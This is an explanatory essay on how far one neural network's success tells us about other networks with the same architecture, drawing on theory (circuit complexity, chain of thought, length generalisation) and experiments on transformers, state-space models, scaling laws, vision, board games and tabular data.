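# What one AI system's success shows about other systems with the same architecture

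## What is the argument from a shared architecture?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does some task well. Engineers choose the program's overall plan, called its architecture, and they reuse the same few architectures. People who want to know what one network can do, or how it does it, therefore often reason from another network with the same architecture. If one network has learned to track the state of a board game, they expect that another with the same architecture may learn to track whatever process produced its own data. Researchers reason this way when they study a small model to understand a large one, and forecasters do so when they ask what the next system will be able to do. Critics reply that nearly everything about a network depends on its data and learned numbers rather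 than its architecture.

### How a network comes to be

A network's architecture is its fixed design, meaning its layers, how they connect and what each of them computes. The computations use numbers called weights, which the architecture doesn't specify and training later sets. Before training starts, software gives the weights random values, called the initialisation, so at that point the network has its complete architecture but no skill.

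Training needs data and a training objective, the quantity that training improves. For a language model, the objective is usually accuracy in predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). In *How a model got its weights*, the cognitive scientist Trott gives the example of a sentence that begins "I like my coffee with cream and", where a good model puts a high probability on "sugar". The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of one eighth gives three. At each training step, an algorithm called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. The Pythia models, open language models that researchers often use for comparisons, went through 143,000 such steps on about 300 billion tokens (Trott,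 2025, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*). Models learn skills in a rough order. Tyler Chang and co-authors, whose work Trott's essay describes, found that small language models first matched the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of longer runs.

After this long first stage, called pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, starting from the pretrained weights rather than random ones.

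Most current language models use the transformer, an architecture in which each position in a sequence draws information from others through attention. A transformer turns each item of its input into a list of numbers, and every layer adds to each list twice. First, the attention step scores how relevant the other positions are, converts the scores into shares that sum to one, and adds information from those positions in proportion. Then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately and adds its result. In symbols, a layer turns its input h into h′ = h + Attn(h) and outputs h′ + MLP(h′). Because each layer adds to the lists instead of overwriting them, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats them as a shared channel from which later layers read. After the last layer, the network converts the final list into probabilities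 for the next item.

This design does not require words. Engineers have also trained transformers on images cut into sequences of small square patches, on proteins, which are chains of amino acids, and on game records, which are lists of moves. To switch from one kind of data to another, they replace the stage that turns items into numbers and the stage that produces an answer, but they can leave the layers between unchanged. Other designs process sequences quite differently. A state-space model, such as Mamba, carries a fixed-size summary forward instead of looking back at every position.

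### The argument and the reply

The argument starts from an observation that one system, the source, does X. Another system, the target, has the same architecture. The target is therefore more likely to do X than one would otherwise have thought, or more likely to do it by the same internal mechanism, meaning the computation a trained network uses to produce its answers.

This is an argument by analogy. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, call its conclusion a candidate inference, a fact posited about the target by completing the structure it shares with the source. In their example, the source is a plumbing system and the target is an electric circuit. Someone who knows that a narrow pipe carries less water might guess that a thin wire carries less current. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes using analogies to suggest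 hypotheses from using them to justify conclusions. Hardly anyone would object to the first use here. If one transformer does X, it makes sense to check whether another does. The dispute is over whether the first transformer's success is a reason to believe, before checking, that the second will also do X.

The argument from a shared architecture needs a premise that people rarely state, which is that the architecture is part of the reason the source system does X. Without that premise, sharing an architecture could be as uninformative as having trained on the same make of chip. Trott's paper identifies a model by its architecture, initial parameters and dataset. Trott asks which other models are likely to have a circuit (a set of connected components that together produce some behaviour) that researchers find in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and on what grounds. The argument from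 a shared architecture matches models only on the first of those three items, so their initial parameters and datasets may differ.

The reply is that the training data and the weights matter more than the architecture. Betker, an engineer who trained many generative models at OpenAI, bluntly claims that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else" (Betker (2023), in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, a passage that Willison (2024) reposted). Another version of the reply stresses the weights, because two networks with the same design and dataset start from different random numbers and may settle on different solutions. If the data determine the outcome, we can infer a good deal from a source about any target that learned from similar data, even one with another architecture. But we can infer little, even about a network with the same architecture and dataset, if the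 outcome depends on the random starting numbers.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists findings of similar internal representations in networks that differ in initialisation, width, architecture and even training data, and cites recent work that traces the similarity to structure in the data. If that holds widely, the target probably does resemble the source, but not because they share an architecture. Betker's claim, however, assumes that the models have enough weights and enough training time. In a real training run, time is limited, so an architecture that learns X sooner may be the only one that learns it before training ends.

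### What one success supports

Much of the disagreement seems to come from confusing three claims of very different strength. The first is that the architecture can represent X, meaning that some setting of the weights would make the network do X. The second is that training tends to find such a setting. The third is that this particular target system has X.

Theorists call the first two expressivity and trainability. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (2025) defines expressivity as whether any set of weights would perform the task, and trainability as whether some procedure could efficiently find such weights from examples. Trainability requires expressivity but is not guaranteed by it. *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (2025) gives an example using the majority function, which returns whichever of two values is more common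 among its inputs. A transformer with ideal weights can compute simple functions of this kind. But the paper proves, under its assumptions, that the error stays large after gradient descent if the number of gradient computations grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It is unclear how much such theorems tell us about practice, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of the theory, calls relating formal results to real trained models a central challenge.

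Whether training finds X also depends on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. For example, the numbers 2, 4, 8 fit both the rule "double each time", which gives 16 next, and the rule n² − n + 2, which gives 14. A network that learns from only those three numbers will therefore continue the series according to its bias.

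A single success proves that an architecture of that design and size can represent X, because the trained weights are an example, provided that the tests really established X and not a shortcut that looks like it. The success is only one data point on whether training tends to find X. It came from one starting point, one dataset and one objective, so it doesn't show how often training would find X again. It also isn't direct evidence about the target. A failure doesn't show that the architecture can't represent X, since suitable weights may exist that training missed.

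How strongly a success supports the weaker-grounded claims depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose the hypothesis is that this architecture is especially good at learning X. If the chance of success is 90% when the hypothesis is true and 30% when it is false, the ratio is 3. If almost any architecture would have succeeded on the same data, the ratio is close to 1 and the success barely changes how probable the hypothesis is. This example doesn't establish how large the ratios are in real cases, but it shows why the reply about data has force even when the success is genuine.

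### When two networks do the same thing inside

Claims about mechanism need evidence from inside the network. A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a chosen fact from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that the network uses it, since later layers may ignore it. An intervention, in which researchers change the internal activity to see whether the output changes as predicted, can supply that causal evidence. Researchers used both methods to test whether Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on Othello moves, had a world model, which is an internal representation of the state or laws of whatever produces the data that the network uses to make its predictions.

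The hypothesis that mechanisms recur across networks is called universality. Its weak form holds that separately trained networks learn the same algorithms, and its strong form that they also learn the same internal representations. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) introduced this distinction and tested it on small networks trained to combine elements of mathematical groups. A simple example of the task is addition on a clock face with 113 hours. According to the paper, a network turns each number into a rotation, multiplies the rotations together and reads off the hour where the result points. Networks of different designs consistently used this method, but the representations they learned (for the clock, the speeds of rotation) varied from one random start to the next, as did the number of representations and the order in which they were learned. Chughtai and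 colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong. Their description of the algorithm has since been disputed. Barez and colleagues recount that a second team called it incomplete and proposed an alternative, and that a third found both accounts incomplete and presented a broader one that includes them. Whether two networks count as using the same algorithm therefore depends partly on whose description is used.

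Trott's paper adds that parts of different networks can match in several ways, including their function, their place in the network and when they appear in training. He tracked attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention in a layer) that attend to the previous token, in Pythia models of four sizes, each trained from nine random starts. The heads appeared on nearly the same schedule in all the models, and their growth curves correlated at 0.99 on average between models of the same size and at 0.95 between sizes. Their positions in the network varied much more. All the models learned from the same data, so we can't attribute the agreement to the architecture alone. Trott also measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the predictions.

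### Degrees of sameness

Two networks with the "same architecture" can be loosely or closely related. In the loosest sense, they belong to one family, such as transformers. Networks with exactly the same design and size are more closely related, and those that also share an initialisation are closer still. The most closely related are networks that developers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights.

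Models that share an architecture only in the loosest degree can still differ in how their attention works. Meta's Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share part of their computation, and DeepSeek-V3 uses another form. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) tested the causal effect of single heads and reports maximum flip rates of 43% to 63% in models with ordinary multi-head attention, against 20% in models with grouped-query attention. The paper warns that findings from multi-head attention may not carry over to grouped-query attention. The difference in flip rates may have another cause unless the models match in everything else, but the warning applies to much of the existing research, which mostly studied multi-head attention.

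Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared most of these degrees in one experiment, though by an indirect measure. They fine-tuned a "teacher" model to favour some animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. They then measured how far the student's probability of naming the animal exceeded that of control students trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. The table gives the results for Pythia models, most of them with 160 million weights. The gain in the last column is the median among students that beat every control.

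| Relation of teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initialisation, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initialisation and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size (160 and 410 million weights) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia paired with OLMo, another model family | 14% | 2.5 |

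The steep drop comes when the two models no longer share pretrained weights. Pairs with the same design but different random initial weights did hardly better than pairs from different families, so an identical design alone made very little difference on this measure. Tang and colleagues label the Pythia–OLMo pairs "different architecture", although both families are transformers and many writers would say they share an architecture.

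The effect of sharing an initialisation varied between models. Among OLMo models, the median gain was 9.6 points for the same pretrained model, 2.1 for pairs that shared an initialisation but not a training corpus, and 3.4 for pairs that shared a corpus but not an initialisation. The Pythia comparison changed only the order of the data, a much smaller change than a new corpus, which may explain part of the difference. Two networks can also have the same capability without one passing a preference for an animal to the other, so these figures rank degrees of sameness for one kind of influence and do not measure the chance that a target shares a source's skill.

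## What does an architecture settle before any training?

One system's success at a task shows that some set of weights lets its architecture do that task. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that no such weights exist for a given architecture and task, and the proof then covers every network with that architecture, regardless of its training data or random starting weights. The best-known such proofs treat a transformer as a circuit.

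### The limit on a single pass

In this theory, a circuit is a set of simple gates wired together without loops. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. These circuits may use threshold gates, which output 1 if at least (or at most) k of their inputs are 1. For example, a gate that allows at most three 1s outputs 0 on 110011, which has four.

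Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision computes only functions in TC0. Here, limited precision means that each number in the network has on the order of log n bits for an input of n tokens, which is enough to store a position in the input. Proofs of this sort build a small circuit for each part of a layer. Attention is the hard part because it averages numbers from all n positions, but threshold gates can do that at a fixed depth. Joining the circuits for all the layers gives a deeper circuit, but its depth still doesn't grow with the length of the input. The weights are only constants in this circuit, so training can't remove the limit.

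The result does not depend much on the exact numerical precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended it to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice. The limit is tighter if the number of bits stays constant as inputs grow. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, such transformers fall into AC⁰, the class of fixed-depth circuits without threshold gates, which provably cannot compute a majority vote.

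Merrill and Sabharwal caution that the theorem concerns inputs that grow without bound, so a real transformer may easily solve a hard problem when the input is short. The theorem also concerns exact solutions, and an approximate one may be good enough.

### Tracking five objects

Balls A, B, C, D and E start in positions 1 to 5. Swapping positions 1 and 3 gives CBADE, swapping 3 and 5 then gives CBEDA, and swapping 2 and 4 gives CDEBA. The order matters, because doing the second swap before the first would put E in position 1 instead of C.

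There are only 120 arrangements, so a person can follow any number of swaps by noting down the current one. A recurrent neural network (RNN), which updates an internal state one item at a time, can do the same with a single layer. A transformer processes all the swaps at once and can combine them only in its fixed stack of layers. It could merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. But eight swaps take three rounds of merging and 1,024 take ten, so a long enough sequence needs more rounds than the layers can perform. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proved that a depth growing with the logarithm of the input length is enough for this kind of task, and found that the depth required in theory closely matched the depth transformers needed in training.

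The stronger conclusion, that no method lets a fixed-depth transformer track five objects at every length, rests on a theorem Barrington proved in the 1980s. It concerns NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Barrington showed that any problem in NC1 can be translated into tracking rearrangements of five objects. If a fixed-depth transformer could do that at every length, then every NC1 problem would lie in TC0 and the two classes would be the same. Complexity theorists widely believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it, or even proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0. The argument doesn't apply to four or fewer objects, because their rearrangements break down into stages of simple counting that TC0 circuits can handle.

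*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that the same structure appears in less artificial tasks, such as evaluating Python code. In chess, a fixed sequence of twelve moves can swap two pieces, so a system that can follow every game can also follow every sequence of swaps, provided the record gives only the start and target squares of each move. Standard chess notation may make the task easier, so the difficulty of tracking a board may depend partly on how the data describe the moves.

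### Writing out the steps

The limit applies to one pass from the input to one output token. A language model that writes out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) reads its own output back in, so the more it writes, the more sequential stages it gains. In the ball example, it can write down the arrangement after every swap. Each new arrangement depends only on the previous one and the next swap, so a fixed number of layers can compute it.

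Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much more a transformer can compute when it writes intermediate steps before answering. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, it can compute very little more. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, it can track any process with finitely many states, including the five balls. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The positive results, about what a transformer can do, assume an idealised form of attention and a slight change to how the network rescales its numbers.

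*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) has since proved that further steps never stop helping. For any reasonable number of steps r(n) that is at least n, and any ε above zero, some problems can't be solved in r(n) steps but can be solved in r(n)^(1+ε). For example, n^1.01 steps can solve problems that n steps can't. Unlike the argument about five objects, this proof doesn't assume that TC0 and NC1 differ.

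Experiments also support this. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), transformers that learned from worked steps always did better at composing five-object permutations than transformers without them, and the gain was largest in networks with few layers. The test was somewhat generous, because the model only had to predict each token of a correct chain, not produce the chain unaided. Even so, anyone who claims, as some forecasters have, that language models have an architectural ceiling needs to specify whether they mean a single pass or a system that can write out intermediate steps.

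### State-space models and a factor of two

Merrill and colleagues proved that two common state-space models, S4 and Mamba, are also confined to TC0, even though they carry a state forward, as an RNN does when it tracks the balls. Both update their state h by the rule hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the current input. In S4 the matrix A is the same at every step. In Mamba it varies with the input but is diagonal, so it can only rescale each entry of the state separately. Unlike swaps of the balls, rescalings have the same combined effect in any order.

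They also trained networks to track the 60 even rearrangements of five objects (those that an even number of swaps produces). A one-layer RNN and a one-layer state-space model with an unrestricted, input-dependent A both handled long sequences. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more and more layers as the sequences grew. The theory predicts this, but these three also needed more layers on a second 60-state task, which TC0 circuits can solve. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from training, or from a limit tighter than TC0.

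A very small design change can give an architecture an ability it lacked. DeltaNet, another recurrent design, multiplies its state by I − βkkᵀ, where k is a vector of length one and β is a number that depends on the input. Take k = (1, −1)/√2. With β = 1, the matrix replaces two entries of the state with their average, so the difference between them is lost. With β = 2, it swaps them. The original design kept β between 0 and 1. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) extended the range to 2 and found that a single layer then fully learned to track swaps of five objects, while five layers with the old range worked only on sequences up to slightly longer than those in training.

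Released models differ in this range. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a language model with 7 billion weights that mixes attention with Gated DeltaNet, a later version of the design. They chose the wider range, and they point out that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 did not. All four models combine attention with a recurrent layer of this kind, but which limits apply to each depends on the range.

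### Impossibility carries over, possibility does not

A proof that no weights let an architecture perform a task applies to every system with that architecture. If a proof shows instead that suitable weights exist, a given system may still fail at the task, since training may never find them.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) shows how far a trained network can fall short of what its architecture makes possible. With the wider range of β, Gated DeltaNet can in theory track any process with finitely many states. The networks in the study had 275 million weights and were trained on sequences of 8 to 256 updates to a set of variables, then tested on up to 64,000. When the updates included swaps, Gated DeltaNet with the wider range was perfect at the training lengths but kept working only to about ten times those lengths. Olmo Hybrid, which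 shares the crucial feature but learned from general text, did no better than chance on swaps at any length.

Other designs show the same gap. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) reports that every model it compared had low accuracy on five-object permutations when sequences were four times as long as in training, even though they all had the wider range. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) also reports that multi-layer state-space models failed to learn some tasks they can express.

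An impossibility proof applies to every system that meets its assumptions, but it describes a mathematical idealisation of the network, and real hardware may not meet those assumptions. An earlier theorem held that recurrent designs with the narrower range could not tell whether a string of identical letters has an even length. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* points out that the theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and constructs a network that does the task by exploiting rounding. Its trained networks with the narrower range also succeeded, unexpectedly, on updates such as "add 5 to x" that wrap around at a maximum value.

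The paper also tested four current commercial models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All of them did well when each update set a variable to a value, but they fell to chance on wrap-around addition and swaps once inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The TC0 limit can't fully explain these failures, because wrap-around addition lies inside TC0 and a long enough chain of thought would in principle handle the swaps.

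### Why training finds anything useful

Existence proofs don't predict what training finds, and the no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out a fully general theory that does. Suppose a task assigns 0 or 1 to each of eight possible inputs, and a learner sees the answers for six. There are four possibilities for the other two answers, and whatever the learner predicts, it gets one of the two right on average across those four. If every way of assigning answers to inputs were equally likely, no architecture would beat any other on unseen inputs, and success on one task would be no reason to expect success on the next.

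*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) replies that real problems are nothing like a random draw from all possible labellings. It measures structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Because there are few short programs, fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore averages almost entirely over patternless data, which people rarely encounter. The paper argues that real problems share a good deal of structure, that neural networks' biases suit that structure, and that a preference for simple answers is enough to learn well on simple data.

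The reply convincingly explains why one learner can succeed in many fields, but it supports the argument from a shared architecture less than it may appear to. If most neural networks lean towards simple solutions, then one transformer's success is nearly as good a reason to expect success from a different design as from another transformer. The Olmo Hybrid paper takes roughly this view. It recommends making a design as expressive as possible while keeping it trainable and fast, and leaving training to find a simple fit. Older textbooks advised restricting the design so that it could not fit noise.

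### Longer inputs than in training

How simple a program is depends on the language it is written in, and researchers have tried to find the language that suits transformers. They test for length generalisation, which means that a network trained on short inputs stays accurate on longer ones. This is more demanding than testing accuracy at familiar lengths, where a network can do well by using a shortcut instead of the real algorithm.

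*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduced RASP-L, a small programming language without loops or branches, and conjectured that transformers tend to handle inputs longer than those they were trained on when a RASP-L program can solve the task. According to *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), the tasks on which they did so included counting, sorting, finding the most common item and copying sequences with no repeated items. They struggled to do so on addition, parity (whether the number of ones is odd) and copying sequences that may contain repeats, none of which had a known RASP-L program.

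Programs in C-RASP, a later and more exact formalism, count the earlier positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. They can check whether brackets balance, for instance, by comparing the number of opening and closing brackets so far. They cannot express parity, where changing any single digit reverses the answer. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proved that if a C-RASP program solves a task, an idealised learner will settle on a solution that works at longer lengths. Design details also matter, since basic C-RASP cannot check whether a string of identical letters has an even length, but a version that can use information about positions can.

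The idealised learner is not gradient descent. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that the guarantee concerns a series of transformers, trained on ever longer inputs, that converges on one algorithm. Experiments nevertheless fit the theory quite well. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trained transformers to recognise patterns in strings of up to 200 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Across random starts, accuracy stayed high for patterns within C-RASP and declined for those outside it. Membership in TC0 would not have predicted this difference. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) notes that the tasks in an earlier set of experiments all lie in TC0 but vary greatly in whether they extend to longer inputs.

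This is probably the best theoretical support for reasoning from a shared architecture, since researchers could predict what training would find from the design and the task, without looking at the weights. The support is limited because the tasks are small and formal, and the networks learned each one directly. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the C-RASP framework the most predictive one known, but reports that nobody can compute in general how long the training inputs need to be. This may explain why transformers in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* lost accuracy on long inputs even when each variable kept its first value throughout. Transformers without position information failed as soon as inputs exceeded the training length, although the theory implies that they should handle this task easily.

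Training data also affect what models with the same architecture learn. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) trained models on records of code being run, in which print-outs occasionally revealed the variables' values. Transformers quickly lost the ability to track permutations as the print-outs became rarer.

### Transformers with random inner weights

Another way to see what an architecture contributes is to leave most of the network untrained. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) kept the weights in the two hidden layers of its transformers at their random starting values. It trained only the embeddings, which turn tokens and positions into lists of numbers, and the unembedding, which turns the final list into an answer. These networks consistently reached perfect accuracy on all four of the paper's algorithmic tasks across ten random starts,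 and sometimes beat fully trained LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. Success generally required training both the embeddings and the unembedding. The random networks' attention patterns resembled those of fully trained transformers.

The inner weights were untrained and differed across all ten networks, so neither a lucky initialization nor learned inner weights can explain the success. A random transformer evidently contains enough useful computation that training only the input and output layers can select what a simple task needs. That selection still depended on the training data, however, and the four algorithmic tasks are very different from most of what people want to predict about a large language model.

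## Does an architecture that succeeds in one domain usually succeed in others?

Transformers and some other architectures have done well in many domains, mostly where training data were plentiful or a simulator could produce them. But on tabular data and time series, much simpler methods have beaten transformers trained from scratch.

### One scaling formula for many kinds of data

One of the broadest tests of a single architecture came from OpenAI. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers to predict the next item in images, videos, captioned pictures and answers to maths problems, and set the results beside earlier ones for language. In every domain the loss closely followed one formula:

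L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x is either the number of weights in the model or the amount of computation used to train it. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains at any scale because the data are partly unpredictable. The second term, the reducible loss, shrinks as x grows, and the exponent α sets how fast. If α is 0.24, for example, making the model ten times as large cuts the reducible loss by about 42%, because 10^−0.24 is about 0.58.

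Henighan and colleagues also asked how large a model should be for a given computing budget C, which can train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. The best size grew in proportion to C^β, with β near 0.7 in every domain. At that value, when the budget grows tenfold, the best model is about five times as large and is trained on about twice as much data.

| Data | α for model size | Fall in reducible loss from a model 10 times as large | β |
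|---|---|---|---|
| Language (earlier work) | 0.07 | 15% (of the whole loss) | 0.73 |
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 0.24 | 42% | 0.64 |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 0.22 | 40% | 0.75 |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 0.13 | 26% | 0.65 |
| Video | 0.24 | 42% | 0.71 |
| Maths problems | 0.16 | 31% | 0.69 |

The language figure is for the whole loss because the data didn't allow a meaningful estimate of L∞.

The similar values of β surprised the researchers. They also noticed that two of their trends contradict each other if extended far enough, so at least one had to break down. DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments in 2022 pointed to a β of about 0.5, and developers of language models have since moved towards using more data for each weight. The values of β may therefore have been similar across domains partly because the models were trained in a similar way.

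The values of α differed much more, and the data seem to explain most of the difference. Increasing the image size from 8×8 to 32×32 pixels nearly halved α, although the networks were essentially identical apart from the length of their inputs. Someone who knew only the language result could have predicted the form of the curve for images but not its steepness. The "single architecture" was also a family of networks with different shapes, since the best ratio of width (the length of the list of numbers for each token) to number of layers was about 100 for language but between 5 and 10 for images and maths.

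A later image generator followed a similar curve. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) reports a power law with an exponent of 0.23 across 12 models with 18 million to 2 billion weights.

These results support the expectation that a transformer's loss will fall smoothly in a new domain, but they are weaker evidence about its skills. On maths problems harder than those in training, models of different sizes did about equally well if they had the same training loss, so size by itself didn't help them extrapolate. But in image classification, accuracy after fine-tuning kept improving with size even when the loss on generating images had almost stopped falling. Henighan and colleagues trained only transformers, so their experiments can't show that another architecture would have done worse. They suggested paying less attention to the details of architectures and more to what happens as models,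 data and computation grow.

### Images and the amount of data

The vision transformer can be compared directly with convolutional networks, which were the best image classifiers until 2020. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every place in a picture. This design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. A transformer has to learn most of this from data.

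In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied an almost unmodified language transformer to images. They treated square patches of each picture as words, so a picture 224 pixels wide became a sequence of 196 patches. They pretrained the network on labelled collections of different sizes and measured its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. One model with 307 million weights scored 76.5% after pretraining on 1.3 million images, 85.2% after 14 million and 87.1% after 303 million.

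ResNets, a common convolutional design, did better than vision transformers when trained on the smallest collection, of 1.3 million images, and worse when trained on the larger ones. The team also compared the two designs on random subsets of the largest collection, without adjusting the settings for each subset. A small vision transformer did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed on 9 million images, but better on 90 million or more. Someone who had tried only the smallest collection could reasonably have concluded that the transformer's success with language didn't carry over to vision.

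Dosovitskiy and colleagues summarise the result as "large scale training trumps inductive bias". But with 303 million images, the largest ResNet scored 87.2%, marginally above the large transformer, though it needed about twice as much computation to train. On average over five datasets, the vision transformers needed a quarter to a half as much computation as the ResNets to reach the same accuracy. When data were plentiful, the choice between these two architectures mostly affected how much computation was needed to reach a given accuracy.

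### One method for three board games

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero combines a convolutional network with a search through possible continuations. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses the suggestions to decide which continuations to explore. AlphaZero produces its own training data by playing against itself. Training shifts the network's suggestions towards the moves the search favoured, and its estimates towards the actual results of the games.

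The DeepMind team had developed the method for Go, in AlphaGo Zero. For AlphaZero, they used the same network design and settings for chess, shogi and Go, except that they scaled the random exploration to the typical number of legal moves in each game. They trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights, for 700,000 steps, which took 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It won 90 games and lost 8 against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and won 60 and lost 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

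Chess and shogi were a fair test of generality because they suit a convolutional network less well than Go does. Go's rules are the same everywhere on the board, and stones interact with their neighbours. In chess, a pawn has special moves on certain ranks, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

Only the design and the training method carried over. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on learning in games, a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. The textbook also points out that the generality was limited to three games. All three have two players, fully visible positions and exact rules, which the programmers supplied. The search could therefore simulate any continuation perfectly, and scoring each finished game correctly took almost no effort. Success under those conditions is modest evidence that the architecture would succeed at a task like negotiation,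 where nobody can write down the rules or score millions of attempts.

### One configuration for more than 150 tasks

DreamerV3 covers a much wider range of tasks. It learns by trial and error with three networks: a world model that predicts the results of actions, a critic that estimates how good those results are, and an actor that chooses what to do. The critic and actor train on sequences that the world model generates. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) used the same settings for more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes.

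DreamerV3 beat specialised programs in most of these domains. On 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, it did better with 100 million frames than earlier agents had with a billion steps. On 16 games with randomly generated levels, it only matched a tuned rival. On a test that allows about two hours of play in each Atari game, another program, EfficientZero, scored highest, but it also reset levels early, which makes the comparison difficult. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still describes DreamerV3 as strong across diverse benchmarks and competitive on the two-hour test.

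The best-known result came from Minecraft, where a player must obtain a sequence of 12 items to reach a diamond. Every DreamerV3 agent the team trained found diamonds within 100 million steps without human examples, and none of the other programs they compared did. However, *TransDreamerV3* (2025) reports that DreamerV3 solves this task only occasionally. Both can be true because an agent may find a diamond at some point in training and still fail on most attempts.

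Much of DreamerV3's generality comes from how it trains. Tasks differ widely in the size of their rewards, so settings that suit one can ruin learning on another. DreamerV3 therefore compresses large numbers with the function sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1), which turns a reward of 1 into 0.69 and a reward of 1,000 into 6.9. When Hafner and colleagues removed this and similar techniques one at a time on 14 tasks, every removal lowered average performance. Each technique was critical for some tasks but might make no difference to others. The same networks with ordinary training would probably have looked much less general.

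### Tables

Companies and hospitals hold much of their data in tables, where each row is a case and each column a different kind of fact. The usual methods for predicting from tables are built on decision trees. A decision tree makes a prediction from a series of questions such as "is income above 30,000?", and the leading methods combine the predictions of many trees.

*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared three tree-based methods with four neural networks, two of them transformers, on 45 datasets. The main comparison used at most 10,000 training rows and tried about 400 combinations of settings per method per dataset. The tree-based methods did better no matter how many combinations were tried. The gap was narrower when the tables contained only numbers, but most of it remained.

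The researchers then altered the data to find out why. When they smoothed out abrupt changes in the training answers, the trees became much less accurate, but the networks' accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that the real patterns were irregular and that the networks had not been learning them. A tree can easily represent a sudden jump at an income of 30,000, whereas a network tends to fit smooth curves.

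Tables also contain many useless columns. Removing up to half of the columns, least important first, made little difference to a tree-based method, but useless columns did more harm to MLPs, a type of neural network. The paper connects this to how MLPs treat columns. An MLP would learn about equally well if someone replaced age and income with two mixtures of age and income, so it doesn't benefit from each original column having its own meaning. A tree does benefit, because it splits the data on one column at a time.

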